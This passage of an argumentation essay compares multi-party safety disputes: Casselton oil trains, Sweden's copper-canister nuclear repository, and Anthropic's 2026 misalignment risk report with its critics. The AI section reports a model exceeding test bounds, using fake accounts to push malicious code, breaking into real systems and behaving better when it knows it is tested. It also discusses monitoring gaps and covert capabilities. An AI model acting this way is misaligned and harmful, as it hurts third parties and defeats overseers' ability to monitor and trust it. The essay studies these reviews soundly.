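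| Governor of North Dakota | Improve the tank cars first |
| Residents of Casselton | Slow down the trains and the oil production |

The industry was several parties. Different companies produce the oil, own the rail cars and run the railways, so the railways could call for better cars partly at other companies' expense. The governor and the residents both wanted change, but the governor's change would let the oil business keep growing, while the residents questioned how fast it should grow.

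The officials who criticised the industry had different jobs. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates the causes of accidents and makes recommendations. Regulators such as the Federal Railroad Administration write binding rules, consulting the industry as they do so. At Casselton, the safety board reported punctures in 18 of the 20 oil cars that derailed. An investigator treats this as a finding about a past event, which a railway could dispute only by showing that the board had miscounted or misunderstood the crash. But a railway can accept the finding and still object when a regulator uses it to justify a rule about thousands of other cars, on the grounds that the rule would cost too much.

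The industry had argued the same way after an earlier accident. In 2011 the railways and car owners agreed to build stronger new cars but resisted improving the old ones because of the cost, and because new cars would soon replace them anyway. These arguments are relevant to a regulator deciding what to require, but they don't rebut an investigator's claim that the old cars are dangerous. According to the article, none of the cars had caused an accident, but a regulator can still require cars that survive accidents with other causes.

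The division between looking back and looking ahead is not sharp. The safety board urged regulators to act, so it was criticizing them as well as the industry. But the board could only recommend a rule, while the regulators had to be ready to defend one.

Aakhus and Lewiński find five venues in the article:

- Kerry's Kitchen, a coffee shop where residents gather
- a closed meeting of railway executives, regulators and the transportation secretary
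- private negotiations between the oil industry and regulators
- the home of the assistant fire chief, whose wife suggested that they sell it and move
- the newspaper itself

Residents can say what they like in the coffee shop, but nobody has to answer them. In the closed meeting, executives promised to consider slower trains and safer routes. The residents had the most direct interest in those promises but were not there to question the executives. After meeting regulators, the American Petroleum Institute also promised to share test data about the oil that it had treated as its own property. If it shared the data only with regulators, Casselton's fire chief might still not know how the oil would burn.

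The list may count one meeting as two venues. The reporters write that the oil institute made its promise after "the recent meeting with regulators", which could easily be the meeting they have already described. This is a small point, but it shows how little we can conclude from one news story. The residents' position comes from the owner of the coffee shop, who told the reporters what "most people" thought. Environmental groups do not appear at all, as Aakhus and Lewiński acknowledge. The reporters chose the speakers and put their remarks side by side, so we often can't tell whether anybody was replying to anybody else. We also can't tell why a party used a particular venue. To show that the railways were venue shopping, we would need evidence that they could have argued elsewhere and expected to do worse there.

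Aakhus and Lewiński offer the article as an illustration and do not claim to have analysed its venues in full. We need documents from each venue to see whether an argument changes when it moves from one to another.

### Sweden's copper canisters

Such documents exist for the dispute over Sweden's nuclear waste. In March 2011 SKB, a company owned by the country's nuclear power producers, applied to bury about 12,000 tonnes of spent fuel at Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar. It would seal the fuel in 6,000 canisters, each with a copper shell 50 millimetres thick around a cast-iron insert. The canisters would sit in rock about 470 metres down, packed in bentonite, a clay that swells when it absorbs water. The work would take about 70 years.

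SKB's safety analysis, SR-Site, is about 900 pages long and covers a million years. Its main claim is that the repository meets the regulator's *risk criterion*. According to the Swedish Government's eventual licence decision, *Ansökan om tillstånd enligt lagen (1984:3) om kärnteknisk verksamhet* (2022), this criterion limits the annual risk of harm to one in a million for a representative person in the most exposed group. That risk corresponds to a radiation dose of about a hundredth of the natural background.

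The company needed approval under two laws. According to the Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste's *The licensing process*, the Nuclear Activities Act covers only radiation safety, while the Environmental Code also covers matters such as noise and the protection of nature. The government would decide under both laws, but different bodies prepared the decisions. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM) reviewed the application under the Act, and the Land and Environment Court, part of a district court near Stockholm, reviewed it under the Code. The two host municipalities had a veto only under the Code.

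Many of the same people argued in both places. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM) advised the court, and several of its experts took part in the main hearing in autumn 2017, according to its *Final repository for radioactive waste and spent nuclear fuel*. MKG, an office through which Swedish environmental organisations review nuclear waste plans, also took part. The National Council for Nuclear Waste, a separate body, advised the government.

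The main technical dispute was about copper. SKB held that copper would last extremely well in the closed repository, where hardly any oxygen should remain around the canisters. In 1986 Gunnar Hultquist, a researcher at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, began an experiment that, according to the campaign website nonuclear.se, showed that copper corrodes even in water without oxygen. SKB disputed his results for decades.

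MKG also pointed to underground tests. In one, FEBEX, copper that had lain in clay for 18 years had developed pits. SKB blamed oxygen that had leaked in. MKG replied that such a mixture of clay and copper uses up its oxygen within weeks or months, so a leak could not explain the damage. In SKB's own long-term test, LOT, researchers had recovered a package after five years and found what MKG calls "unexpectedly high corrosion". MKG wanted SKB to dig up another package and says SKB refused.

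### Two statements on one day

The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM) and the court both reported to the government on 23 January 2018. In its *Pronouncement on licence applications for permission to develop facilities for final management* (2018), SSM recommended a licence and concluded that SKB's design "has the potential" to meet the requirements for long-term safety. SKB would have to submit a fuller safety report and get SSM's approval before each stage (construction, test operation and routine operation). SSM expected SKB to deal with the remaining technical issues along the way.

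The Land and Environment Court (2018) unanimously disagreed. It said the project was permissible if SKB first supplied evidence that the repository would be safe in the long term despite five uncertainties about the canister.

| | SSM | The court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Nuclear Activities Act | Environmental Code |
| Question | Can SKB meet the safety requirements as its work goes on? | Has SKB shown that the repository will be safe? |
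| Does research after the government's decision count? | Yes, SSM will review it at each stage | No |
| Advice | Grant the licence, with conditions | Allow the project only if SKB first gives more evidence about the canister |

The court placed a heavy burden of proof on SKB because the waste is so dangerous, but it accepted small uncertainties. It wanted a full investigation to demonstrate safety for the first 1,000 years, and thought nobody could demand a full investigation of leaks after 100,000 years or more.

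The court then began with SKB's conclusion that the repository met SSM's risk criterion. It collected the uncertainties raised anywhere in the case, including in the critics' submissions and testimony, and compared them with the ones SKB had allowed for in its analysis. If SKB had missed any, the court asked whether they were large enough, taken together, to put the conclusion in doubt.

SKB had allowed for the uncertainties about the clay and missed only a few minor ones about the rock, but it had missed several serious ones about the canister. Copper might corrode in water without oxygen. Sulphide might cause pits in the copper, or cracks where it is under stress. Hydrogen might make it brittle, and radiation might worsen the pitting, cracking and brittleness. The "sauna effect", a build-up of salt in the holes around the canisters, might also worsen the pitting and cracking. SKB's calculations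 put the risk well below the criterion, which gave the court some room to accept extra uncertainty, but the court thought these uncertainties were too serious to accept.

The court found that SKB had not shown that the canisters would hold. Either side would have been wrong to read this as a finding that they would fail. Hultquist had died in 2016. On the day of the statement, colleagues left flowers on his grave with a note congratulating him on winning in the end. He had won recognition that his question was open and mattered, but not agreement that he was right.

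People also disagreed about what answer the court had given. MKG's *Translation into English of the Swedish Environmental Court's opinion* said that the court had said no. World Nuclear News' *Swedish government gives go-ahead for used fuel repository*, published four years later, described both statements as "positive opinions". The court's "permissible if" was neither a plain yes nor a plain no, so the industry could quote "permissible" and the critics could quote "if". After the two statements, the municipality of Östhammar cancelled the referendum it had planned for that March, as SKB's *Two statements on the spent fuel repository* reports. The cancellation closed one more venue for the argument, at least for the moment.

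### From the court to the government

SKB's managing director, Eva Halldén, admitted the same day that the company had not fully answered the court's questions about the canister. Although she made the admission in an SKB press release, *The Land and Environment Court's statement in the environmental licensing process*, anyone could now use it against the company in either case.

The government invited SKB to supply what was missing. SKB replied in March 2019 and says it compiled the results in around twenty new reports and scientific publications. So the company answered an objection from the court by writing to a ministry, and the ministry asked SSM and others to comment on the answer.

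According to the Swedish Government's *Tillåtlighetsprövning enligt 17 kap. miljöbalken av anläggningar i ett sammanhängande system* (2022), SKB replied that only one of the processes, a form of pitting, affected the total risk. SKB added it to the calculations. Even with pessimistic assumptions about the clay, the highest dose in a million years was about a tenth of the dose that corresponds to the risk criterion. The latter is about a hundredth of the natural background, so SKB was predicting a dose of at most about a thousandth of the background.

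SSM consulted two independent groups of experts about the corrosion. One was considerably more critical of SKB's results than the other, and SSM's advisers included researchers who opposed the whole method. After weighing their reports, SSM concluded that SKB had answered the court's questions satisfactorily. SSM still considered the question of whether copper corrodes in water without oxygen unsettled, but thought that any such corrosion would make a negligible difference to a shell 50 millimetres thick. That is a better reply to Hultquist than denying his result, because it would hold even if he was right that the reaction occurs, provided the reaction wasn't fast.

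SSM also told the government what would happen if every canister lost its ability to contain the fuel. People would receive a dose at about the level of the natural background. SSM offered this as a sign that the clay and rock would still protect people. But a critic can use the same figure, because that dose is about 100 times the one that corresponds to the risk criterion. If *p* is the probability that all the canisters fail, and we ignore every other risk, the repository meets the criterion only if

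*p* × 100 × 10⁻⁶ ≤ 10⁻⁶,

so *p* can be at most about 1 in 100. MKG and the Swedish Society for Nature Conservation told the government that a large number of canisters might break within a few hundred years. They and SSM could agree about the clay, the rock and the dose, and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagreed about *p*.

The National Council for Nuclear Waste took neither side. It was not convinced that the later stages of review would settle the remaining questions about the canister, and it wanted more research, especially on the cast iron. But instead of asking the government to refuse, it suggested approving construction and operation separately, or approving the project on condition that SKB continue its research. SKB replied that the research was already planned, and that splitting the decision would be unreasonable and legally impossible.

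On 27 January 2022 the government approved the repository under both laws. Under the Nuclear Activities Act, it asked whether the design *could* meet the requirements as the work went on, which was close to SSM's question. It also made SSM's three later approvals a condition of the licence. Under the Environmental Code, its only special condition was that SKB meet the municipalities at least once a year to discuss local environmental issues. It did not impose the research condition the Council had wanted.

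The government said that it supported SSM's expert assessment. MKG titled its own account *The Swedish government disregards the opinion of the environmental court*. The title is unfair in one respect, since the government had made SKB address the court's five points and had waited four years before deciding. The title is fairer about who judged SKB's reply. MKG and the Society for Nature Conservation had asked the government to reject the application or, failing that, send it back to the court for further review. Instead, the government, which had SSM's assessment, decided for itself that the project was permissible.

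The case later returned to the court, which granted the environmental permit and set conditions for the work, according to World Nuclear News' *Environmental permit granted for Swedish repository*. By then the government had already decided whether to allow the repository, and the court's remaining task was to issue the permit and settle its terms. The permit therefore doesn't show that the judges had changed their minds about the canister.

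### Who answered whom

When people argue in several places, "SKB answered the objection" is an incomplete statement. We also need to know whom it answered, and where.

| Objection | Reply | Who replied, to whom |
|---|---|---|
| The canister might corrode or weaken in five ways | Only one form of pitting matters, and it adds little risk | SKB and SSM, to the government |
| Nobody is clearly responsible for the repository in the distant future | The state has the final responsibility | Parliament, by changing the law in 2020 |
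| Copper corroded too much in the LOT test | New results match the earlier ones, and the test was not designed to study copper corrosion | SKB and SSM, to the government |
| SKB should study other methods, such as deep boreholes | Its account of the alternatives is sufficient | The court, in its statement to the government |
| The government should require more research on the cast iron | The research is already planned | SKB, to the government |

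The question of responsibility fits the fifth assumption especially badly, because nobody could have answered it in the venue where it came up, however good their arguments. The court raised it because a company may no longer exist in a thousand years, and Östhammar refused to take the responsibility itself. Under the law at the time, neither the court nor SSM could assign it to the state. The Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste's *The pronouncements* explains that Parliament then voted for legislation that made the state responsible from November 2020.

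The replies about corrosion satisfied SSM and the government. They also indirectly satisfied the municipality of Östhammar, which said it relied on SSM's judgment about the canister. They didn't satisfy MKG, which still held in its final submissions that SKB had not ruled out leaks above the permitted limits. The government ended the case while MKG still disputed the central claim, though this doesn't mean MKG was right.

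### Was this one argument or two?

SSM and the court were arguably judging two different claims. In January 2018, SSM said that SKB could meet the requirements as its work went on, while the court said that SKB had not yet shown that the repository would be safe. Both may have been correct, just as a driving instructor can be right that a learner is able to pass her test while an examiner is right that she hasn't passed it. If so, the two statements don't contradict each other, so nobody had to work out which was wrong.

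The rules also affected which replies were relevant. Suppose a critic says that nobody knows how radiation will affect pitting, and SKB replies that it will investigate this before it puts any fuel underground. Under the nuclear law that reply is relevant, because SSM can refuse to let the work continue if the investigation goes badly. Before the court it was irrelevant, because the judges held that they could not take later research into account. SKB therefore meets its burden of proof under the nuclear law but not before the court, even though the claim, the objection and the reply are the same.

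One reason to treat the two cases as a single argument is that the court and SSM judged the same design at the same site, and the court took its risk criterion from SSM's regulations. SSM's experts spoke at the court's hearing, MKG's evidence reached the government through both cases, and SKB's 2019 supplement was used in both. SKB obviously could not have told the court one thing about copper and SSM the opposite, as it could have if these were separate arguments.

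SSM and the court may also have disagreed about the canister itself. The court called it the repository's primary safety feature. SSM later stressed that the canister, clay and rock work together and that the government should judge them together. SSM's five-page 2018 statement does not mention copper and leaves technical matters to the attached reviews. MKG, which opposes the project, claims that SSM's main corrosion expert did not want to approve the application at that point. If that is true, part of the disagreement between SSM and the court also existed within SSM.

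One way to decide is to ask whether a change in one place would matter in the others. If a researcher had proved that copper corrodes ten times faster than SKB had assumed, SKB would have had to answer her under both laws. So there was one argument about copper, carried on in the hearing, the ministry and the laboratories at once. But if SSM had decided to review SKB's work in four stages rather than three, the court would have had no reason to change its view, because it was not relying on later stages. Whether SKB had given enough evidence was therefore a separate question under each law.

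A defender of the two-party model could treat each venue as a separate discussion with its own rules. That works well for the burden of proof but badly for what the parties have accepted, because Halldén's admission about the canister still counted when the case moved to the ministry. An analyst of such a dispute should keep one record of what each party has accepted across all the venues, but judge separately in each venue whether the party has met its burden of proof.

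Treating the venues as separate also makes it easier for an objection to go unanswered in all of them. Both SKB and SSM told the court that a permit under the Environmental Code should contain no conditions about radiation safety. That would leave the subject to SSM's later reviews, and the Council doubted that those reviews would settle the questions about the canister. Postponing an objection can also change who gets to pursue it. Östhammar asked to be an active party in the later reviews, and a national campaign against nuclear power asked the government to circulate every later safety report for comment, so neither seems to have assumed it would have a say.

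## A frontier AI safety claim and the parties who dispute it

People can easily forget who raised an objection when it passes from one review to the next. Engineers have several ways of recording objections to a safety case, but most of them suit a dispute between two people, a proposer who makes the argument and a reviewer who criticises it.

### How engineers record an objection

Tim Kelly and colleagues at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s as a way to draw safety cases. Claims go in boxes, and arrows connect each claim to the smaller claims and evidence that support it. Version 3 of the notation's community standard, from 2021, added challenges. For example, someone who doubts that the clay around a waste store will stay dry can add a box labelled "Water seeps in every spring", with an arrow to the claim it challenges. If the challenge succeeds,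 she marks that claim as defeated.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby call such a doubt a *defeater* in Assurance 2.0, their method for building and judging safety cases. The developer writes the doubt into the case and investigates it. If the doubt is right, she has to change the case or the system. Otherwise, she adds an argument against it, and she can leave both in place so later readers know she considered it. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to look for defeaters because people who build a case tend to notice the evidence in its favour.

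In *Computer-assisted safety argument review* (2015), Tangming Yuan, Tim Kelly and Tianhua Xu treat the review as a dialogue game, much like Paul and Olga's, in which the proposer presents the safety argument and the reviewer questions and challenges it.

GSN has symbols for a challenge and its target but none for the challenger. A defeater likewise contains a doubt and the answer to it, and a team that wants to record who raised the doubt has to add the name as a note. Yuan, Kelly and Xu's dialogue identifies the objector, but only because the objector is always the reviewer.

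The name of the person who raised an objection matters when somebody has to decide whether a reply is good enough, though an engineer may not mind if it's missing, since water is equally bad for the clay whoever noticed it. Without it, the company could mark the defeater as refuted because the gauge was broken, and nobody would know to ask Sam, who has seen the water himself. If a reviewer collects forty residents' objections and presents them as her own, the company has to satisfy only her.

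### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has published arguments much like safety cases since October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not negligible risk of misaligned actions that could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and assesses their risks. The format therefore had a proposer and an outside reviewer from the start.

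The disputed claim comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page document published on August 14. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 15, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Its February rating was "very low", but the company raised it after several cybersecurity incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The claim mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model called Model 2, which only Anthropic's staff could use.

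Under Anthropic's broad definition, a process inside a model is misaligned if it could affect what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for Claude. Honest mistakes don't count. The report considers eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe. For example, a model might undermine safety research or run copies of itself outside the company's control.

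Anthropic then divides misalignment into three kinds. Some is already *known*. Unknown misalignment could be *pervasive*, which means that it would appear in many situations, or *context-dependent*, which means that it would appear only in a few. For each kind, the risk is

*p* × *h* × *u*,

where *p* is the chance that the misalignment exists, *h* is the harm to expect if it does, and *u* is the share of that harm that nobody prevents. Anthropic gives these ratings:

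| Kind of misalignment | *p* | *h* | *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because people have seen it | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, taken together with *h* | Low, taken together with *p* | Low |

Anthropic adds two more risks to the sum of these three, one from pathways it hasn't thought of and one from somebody misaligning a model on purpose. It rates both as low.

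The most important premise is Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to deliberately undermine the methods people use to oversee them. Anthropic has not seen signs of severe hidden misalignment, and Claim 1 is its reason for thinking it would have seen them if such misalignment existed. The company accepts that many of its other claims would fail without this one.

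Its argument about prevention also depends on how well it can see what the models do. Anthropic reasons that a model would usually have to try many times to cause a catastrophe, and that somebody would catch at least one attempt. If the chance of catching each attempt is *d*, the chance of catching at least one of *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ.

Even with *d* at only 5%, the formula gives a 99% chance of catching at least one of a hundred attempts, but it assumes that the chance of catching each attempt is independent of the others. If the monitors overlook a whole type of behaviour, they will probably miss the hundredth attempt for the same reason as the first.

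### A reviewer who agreed for other reasons

On October 20, METR published its reply, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

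METR tentatively accepts the claim that the risk was low, but rejects the separate claim that Anthropic's report gives enough reason to be confident of it. The two-party model can describe this disagreement quite well. METR is an antagonist of the second claim, and the burden of proof stays with Anthropic.

METR's reason for agreeing still matters because it affects how long the conclusion will hold. A puppy may be safe around a toddler because its jaws are weak or because somebody has trained it well, but the first reason will not hold when the dog grows up. Similarly, if the risk is low mainly because the models can't do much damage, the next model needs a new argument. If Anthropic and METR voted on the rating, they would agree unanimously, and the vote would hide the difference in their reasons, as majority verdicts hid the reviewers' reasons in the discursive dilemma.

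The limits of a model's capabilities are also hard to establish. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper bound on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that none of the public models METR had previously tested had solved. METR still judged the improvement to be roughly on trend and thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR relied partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic, so even this ground for its agreement was not wholly independent of the developer.

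Jurkovic and colleagues had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out. The examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader who trusts METR should have less confidence in the monitoring, but can't examine the reason. If she asks METR for the reason, METR needs Anthropic's permission to answer fully. Anthropic, which METR is criticising, can therefore prevent METR from meeting its own burden of proof.

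The same problem was more serious when METR investigated a separate question, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. That is a sensible reason to keep the evidence secret, and perhaps a safety reason too, but outsiders still can't tell whether METR interpreted it correctly.

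### Other parties

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, contributed evidence that neither Anthropic nor METR had produced. On August 4, it reported on tests in which it asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In the worst known run, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

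This bears on Anthropic's claim that known misalignment would do little harm. When Anthropic published its risk report ten days later, it acknowledged that it had not yet reviewed AISI's transcripts. It published its assessment of them on October 23, alongside an independent report by AISI. Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. The answer affects how much to trust a good result in an alignment test.

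AISI is clearly a party to that disagreement. But reporting what a model did is different from taking a position on whether the overall risk was low, so this evidence doesn't show whether AISI is for or against Anthropic's rating.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied to each of the eight claims and said he was inclined to call the risk "medium". He thought Claim 1 was probably true for now, although he doubted some of the evidence for it.

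One of Mowshowitz's objections concerns the total risk. Anthropic thought that its arguments would probably still support rating the total "very low", and that it was choosing "low" out of caution. But it also rated one part of that total, the risk from deliberate misalignment, as low. None of the parts can be negative, so the total can't be smaller than any one of them and must be at least low. Mowshowitz is right about this, unless Anthropic was using its labels loosely.

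He also objected to the claim that people would be somewhat likely to prevent harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. If such misalignment exists, nobody has noticed it, and people rarely prevent harm from a fault they haven't noticed. So *u* must be the share of harm that nobody prevents *given* that the misalignment has stayed hidden. In an invented example where *p* is 1 in 100, *p* × *u* is 1 in 1,000 if *u* is 1/10, but 9 in 1,000 if *u* is 9/10, so this seemingly minor step can change the answer ninefold. Anthropic can reply that it rated *p* as very low and claimed only "somewhat likely" prevention.

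The difference between "low" and "medium" is harder to assess. Mowshowitz admits that he knows of no strict definition of these ratings. Without one, two people could agree about every probability and still choose different ratings. SKB and its critics could at least disagree about the same number, because SKB's claim about its waste repository had a numerical limit.

In September, Cotra (2026) complained more broadly, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. She also worried about relying on judgments that outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic's report is more structured than this might suggest, since a critic can dispute it claim by claim. But her point does apply to the rating, because nobody has said what observation would show that the risk was medium.

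Gyges (2026) disputed METR's suitability as a reviewer in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written before METR's October review. Gyges argued that METR had too few staff, was too close to Anthropic, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a research centre with some of them. These facts are relevant to anyone who has to accept METR's judgment without seeing the evidence, though they don't show that the judgment was wrong.

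No regulator had the Swedish government's role, since Anthropic wrote the report under its own Responsible Scaling Policy and was not applying for a licence. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the office doesn't become a party to the dispute until it takes a position. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an external review of the report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so.

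The positions that these parties had stated by November were roughly these:

| Party | Was the risk low? | Main grounds | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Weak covert capabilities, mild known misalignment, monitoring | Continue using the models, and reassess the risk regularly |
| METR | Probably | Limited capabilities | By implication, better evidence before anyone makes the same claim about stronger models |
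| AISI | Its incident report did not address the rating | Unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs | Stop routinely allowing internet access in its cyber tests |
| Mowshowitz | At least low, perhaps medium | Weak arguments about unknown and undetected misalignment | Promise specific safeguards in advance if specified dangers appear |

The last column contains the most disagreement, even though the dispute began with a claim about the first.

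### Which objections received an answer

Parties sometimes answer the easier part of an objection and leave the rest unanswered. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had run about 141,000 tests in which its models had unintended internet access, and had not noticed until it searched its records after incidents at OpenAI. In three of those tests, models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search, of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to examine, and Anthropic found no further incidents as serious as the four it then knew about. The search is good evidence about past incidents in those records, but it does not answer Mowshowitz's question of whether Anthropic would notice the next one in time.

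Anthropic also partly answered Gyges's complaint, whether or not it had the complaint in mind. On October 15, it announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic did have a veto over the October review, although METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that METR changed none of its conclusions. More access and less control from Anthropic make METR a better reviewer, but they don't affect its social ties.

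| Objection | Who raised it | Anthropic's response | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 took harmful actions in AISI's tests | AISI | It published its own assessment in October | Why newer models behaved better |
| Models may behave better when they know it is a test | METR, in March, about an earlier model; Mowshowitz | It says this only partly weakens its tests, and lists it as a limitation | How much it weakens them |
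| Anthropic didn't notice that models were on the internet | Mowshowitz | It searched 481 million transcripts | Whether it would notice in time |
| People can't prevent harm from misalignment they haven't found | Mowshowitz | It claims only that prevention is "somewhat likely" | Most of the objection |
| METR isn't independent enough | Gyges | It gave METR more access and gave up a veto | Social ties and staffing |
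| Monitoring is weaker than the public evidence suggests | METR | Outsiders can't judge any response without the examples | Whether METR is right |

Anthropic answered objections best when it could look something up, and less well when they concerned an inference. This is understandable, because more transcripts don't help much in deciding what a lack of bad behaviour in transcripts proves.

The table also includes the names that GSN and Assurance 2.0 leave out. Without them, the objection about tests would appear once, as a limitation that Anthropic had listed. It would look like candour on the company's part, and a reader wouldn't know that its main reviewer had pressed the same point in March.

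### Words from one venue as evidence in another

Anthropic also wrote to the US Congress about the incidents in which its models broke into real systems, calling them "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, attributed the recent incidents to poor operational security and to two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

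The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because a model can do harm while pursuing an assigned task without having a bad goal of its own. But misalignment, as Anthropic's risk report defines it, doesn't require a bad goal. Someone in Congress who read only the letter could easily conclude that the incidents had nothing to do with misalignment, which Anthropic did not believe.

Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, later included the letter in a public list of criticisms of Anthropic. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that the company had already walked the statement back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed in a social media reply to Calvin that the company could have handled the matter better. The letter wasn't addressed to Calvin, but he could use it because Anthropic has one public record for all audiences.

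Statements made elsewhere can also be used in court. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to a Claims Journal report that month, the nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced AI models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

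Leaders usually give such warnings to persuade governments or the public to take the danger seriously. The nonprofits can now use them as premises that the companies are poorly placed to deny. But the warnings don't refute Anthropic's claim about July. If we write

*W* = {future AI could threaten humanity}
*L* = {the risk from the models of July 2026 was low},

then *W* ∪ *L* is consistent. Anthropic can accept both, just as somebody can say that a small fire is under control but could burn down the house if it grows.

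The warnings do more to support the nonprofits' case about what should happen next. A company that has publicly accepted *W* can't fairly demand that its critics first prove there is any danger. It has to explain why it should keep building stronger models anyway. Amodei gave an explanation of this kind, whether good or bad, when he replied to Calvin that a responsible company at the frontier can raise the standards of the whole industry.

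The suit has five defendants, so the nonprofits also need to attribute each warning to the right one. If Google denies a danger that only Anthropic's chief executive has described, the nonprofits would commit a collateral straw man by accusing Google of contradicting itself. When a warning came from a company's leader, they need to show that he was speaking for the company and not just for himself.

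### The six assumptions

The assumption of two roles fails because METR agrees with Anthropic's conclusion while attacking its case, and also makes risk claims of its own. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR was the proposer there, and others could review its claims. Anthropic's risk report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. According to Mowshowitz, that review raises the worry that a developer who knows which measures it will use may end up with models that merely do well on them. Sylvan, who allowed computers to take part in a polylogue, would probably have counted Claude as a participant, but Lewiński's definition of a party mentions only people.

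For some purposes, it is enough to treat the disputed question as having two answers, that the risk was low or that it wasn't. But "not low" covers both "very low" and "medium", so two people who reject Anthropic's rating could disagree with each other more than either disagrees with Anthropic. Govier's warning that negative terms tell us little applies here. What should follow from the rating is an open question.

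The parties also do not take turns answering one opponent at a time. With its October assessment of the AISI tests, Anthropic answered AISI, filled a gap in its own risk report and gave METR and Mowshowitz new evidence. The timing of replies is irregular too. METR published its review of the August report more than nine weeks after Anthropic released it, and in the meantime Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident and changed METR's terms of access.

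The assumption of shared premises and a common record holds reasonably well between Anthropic and METR, because METR could read the internal report, but it fails badly for everyone else. Public critics can hold Anthropic to what it has published, but they can't test a premise against the withheld examples. In Lewiński's terms, Anthropic and METR have local common ground that Mowshowitz and the nonprofits don't share. An argument between Anthropic and METR can therefore be good even if nobody else has reason to accept it, except on METR's word.

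The argument has no single forum with fixed rules. The parties have argued in a risk report, blogs, social media and a letter to Congress, and the nonprofits have taken the wider question of further development to court. Anthropic, one of the parties, also writes some of the rules. It decides what its Responsible Scaling Policy requires, and since the previous report it had revised the policy's thresholds for two other kinds of risk. SKB, by contrast, could try to persuade its regulator but couldn't change the risk criterion.

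Finally, no party has conceded, and perhaps none will have to. Anthropic's claim describes the risk on July 15. Once people start using a newer model, the claim becomes less important without becoming false, and Anthropic can make a new claim in the next report. In the dispute over copper canisters, by contrast, critics had more than thirty years to argue about the same metal. Critics of an AI safety claim may still be waiting for an answer about one model when the developer moves on to another. An objection to the general method, such as the one about models that recognise tests, is more likely to stay relevant than an objection to a single result.

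### Would one competent reviewer be enough?

Someone could accept all this and still think that a safety claim needs only a developer and one good reviewer, and that other parties enlarge the dispute without improving the answer much.

The record supports this view. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it objected that several of the supporting claims were weak. It worried most that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment assessment, a point public commentators were still making in August. Anthropic had sent METR a second version of the report within three weeks of the first. An outsider who wrote a long post about the same weaknesses would have repeated what a better-informed reviewer had already said.

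The prospect of a review can also be useful before the reviewer has found anything or won an argument. Anthropic's first search for incidents missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. The company discovered them in August while preparing material to share with METR.

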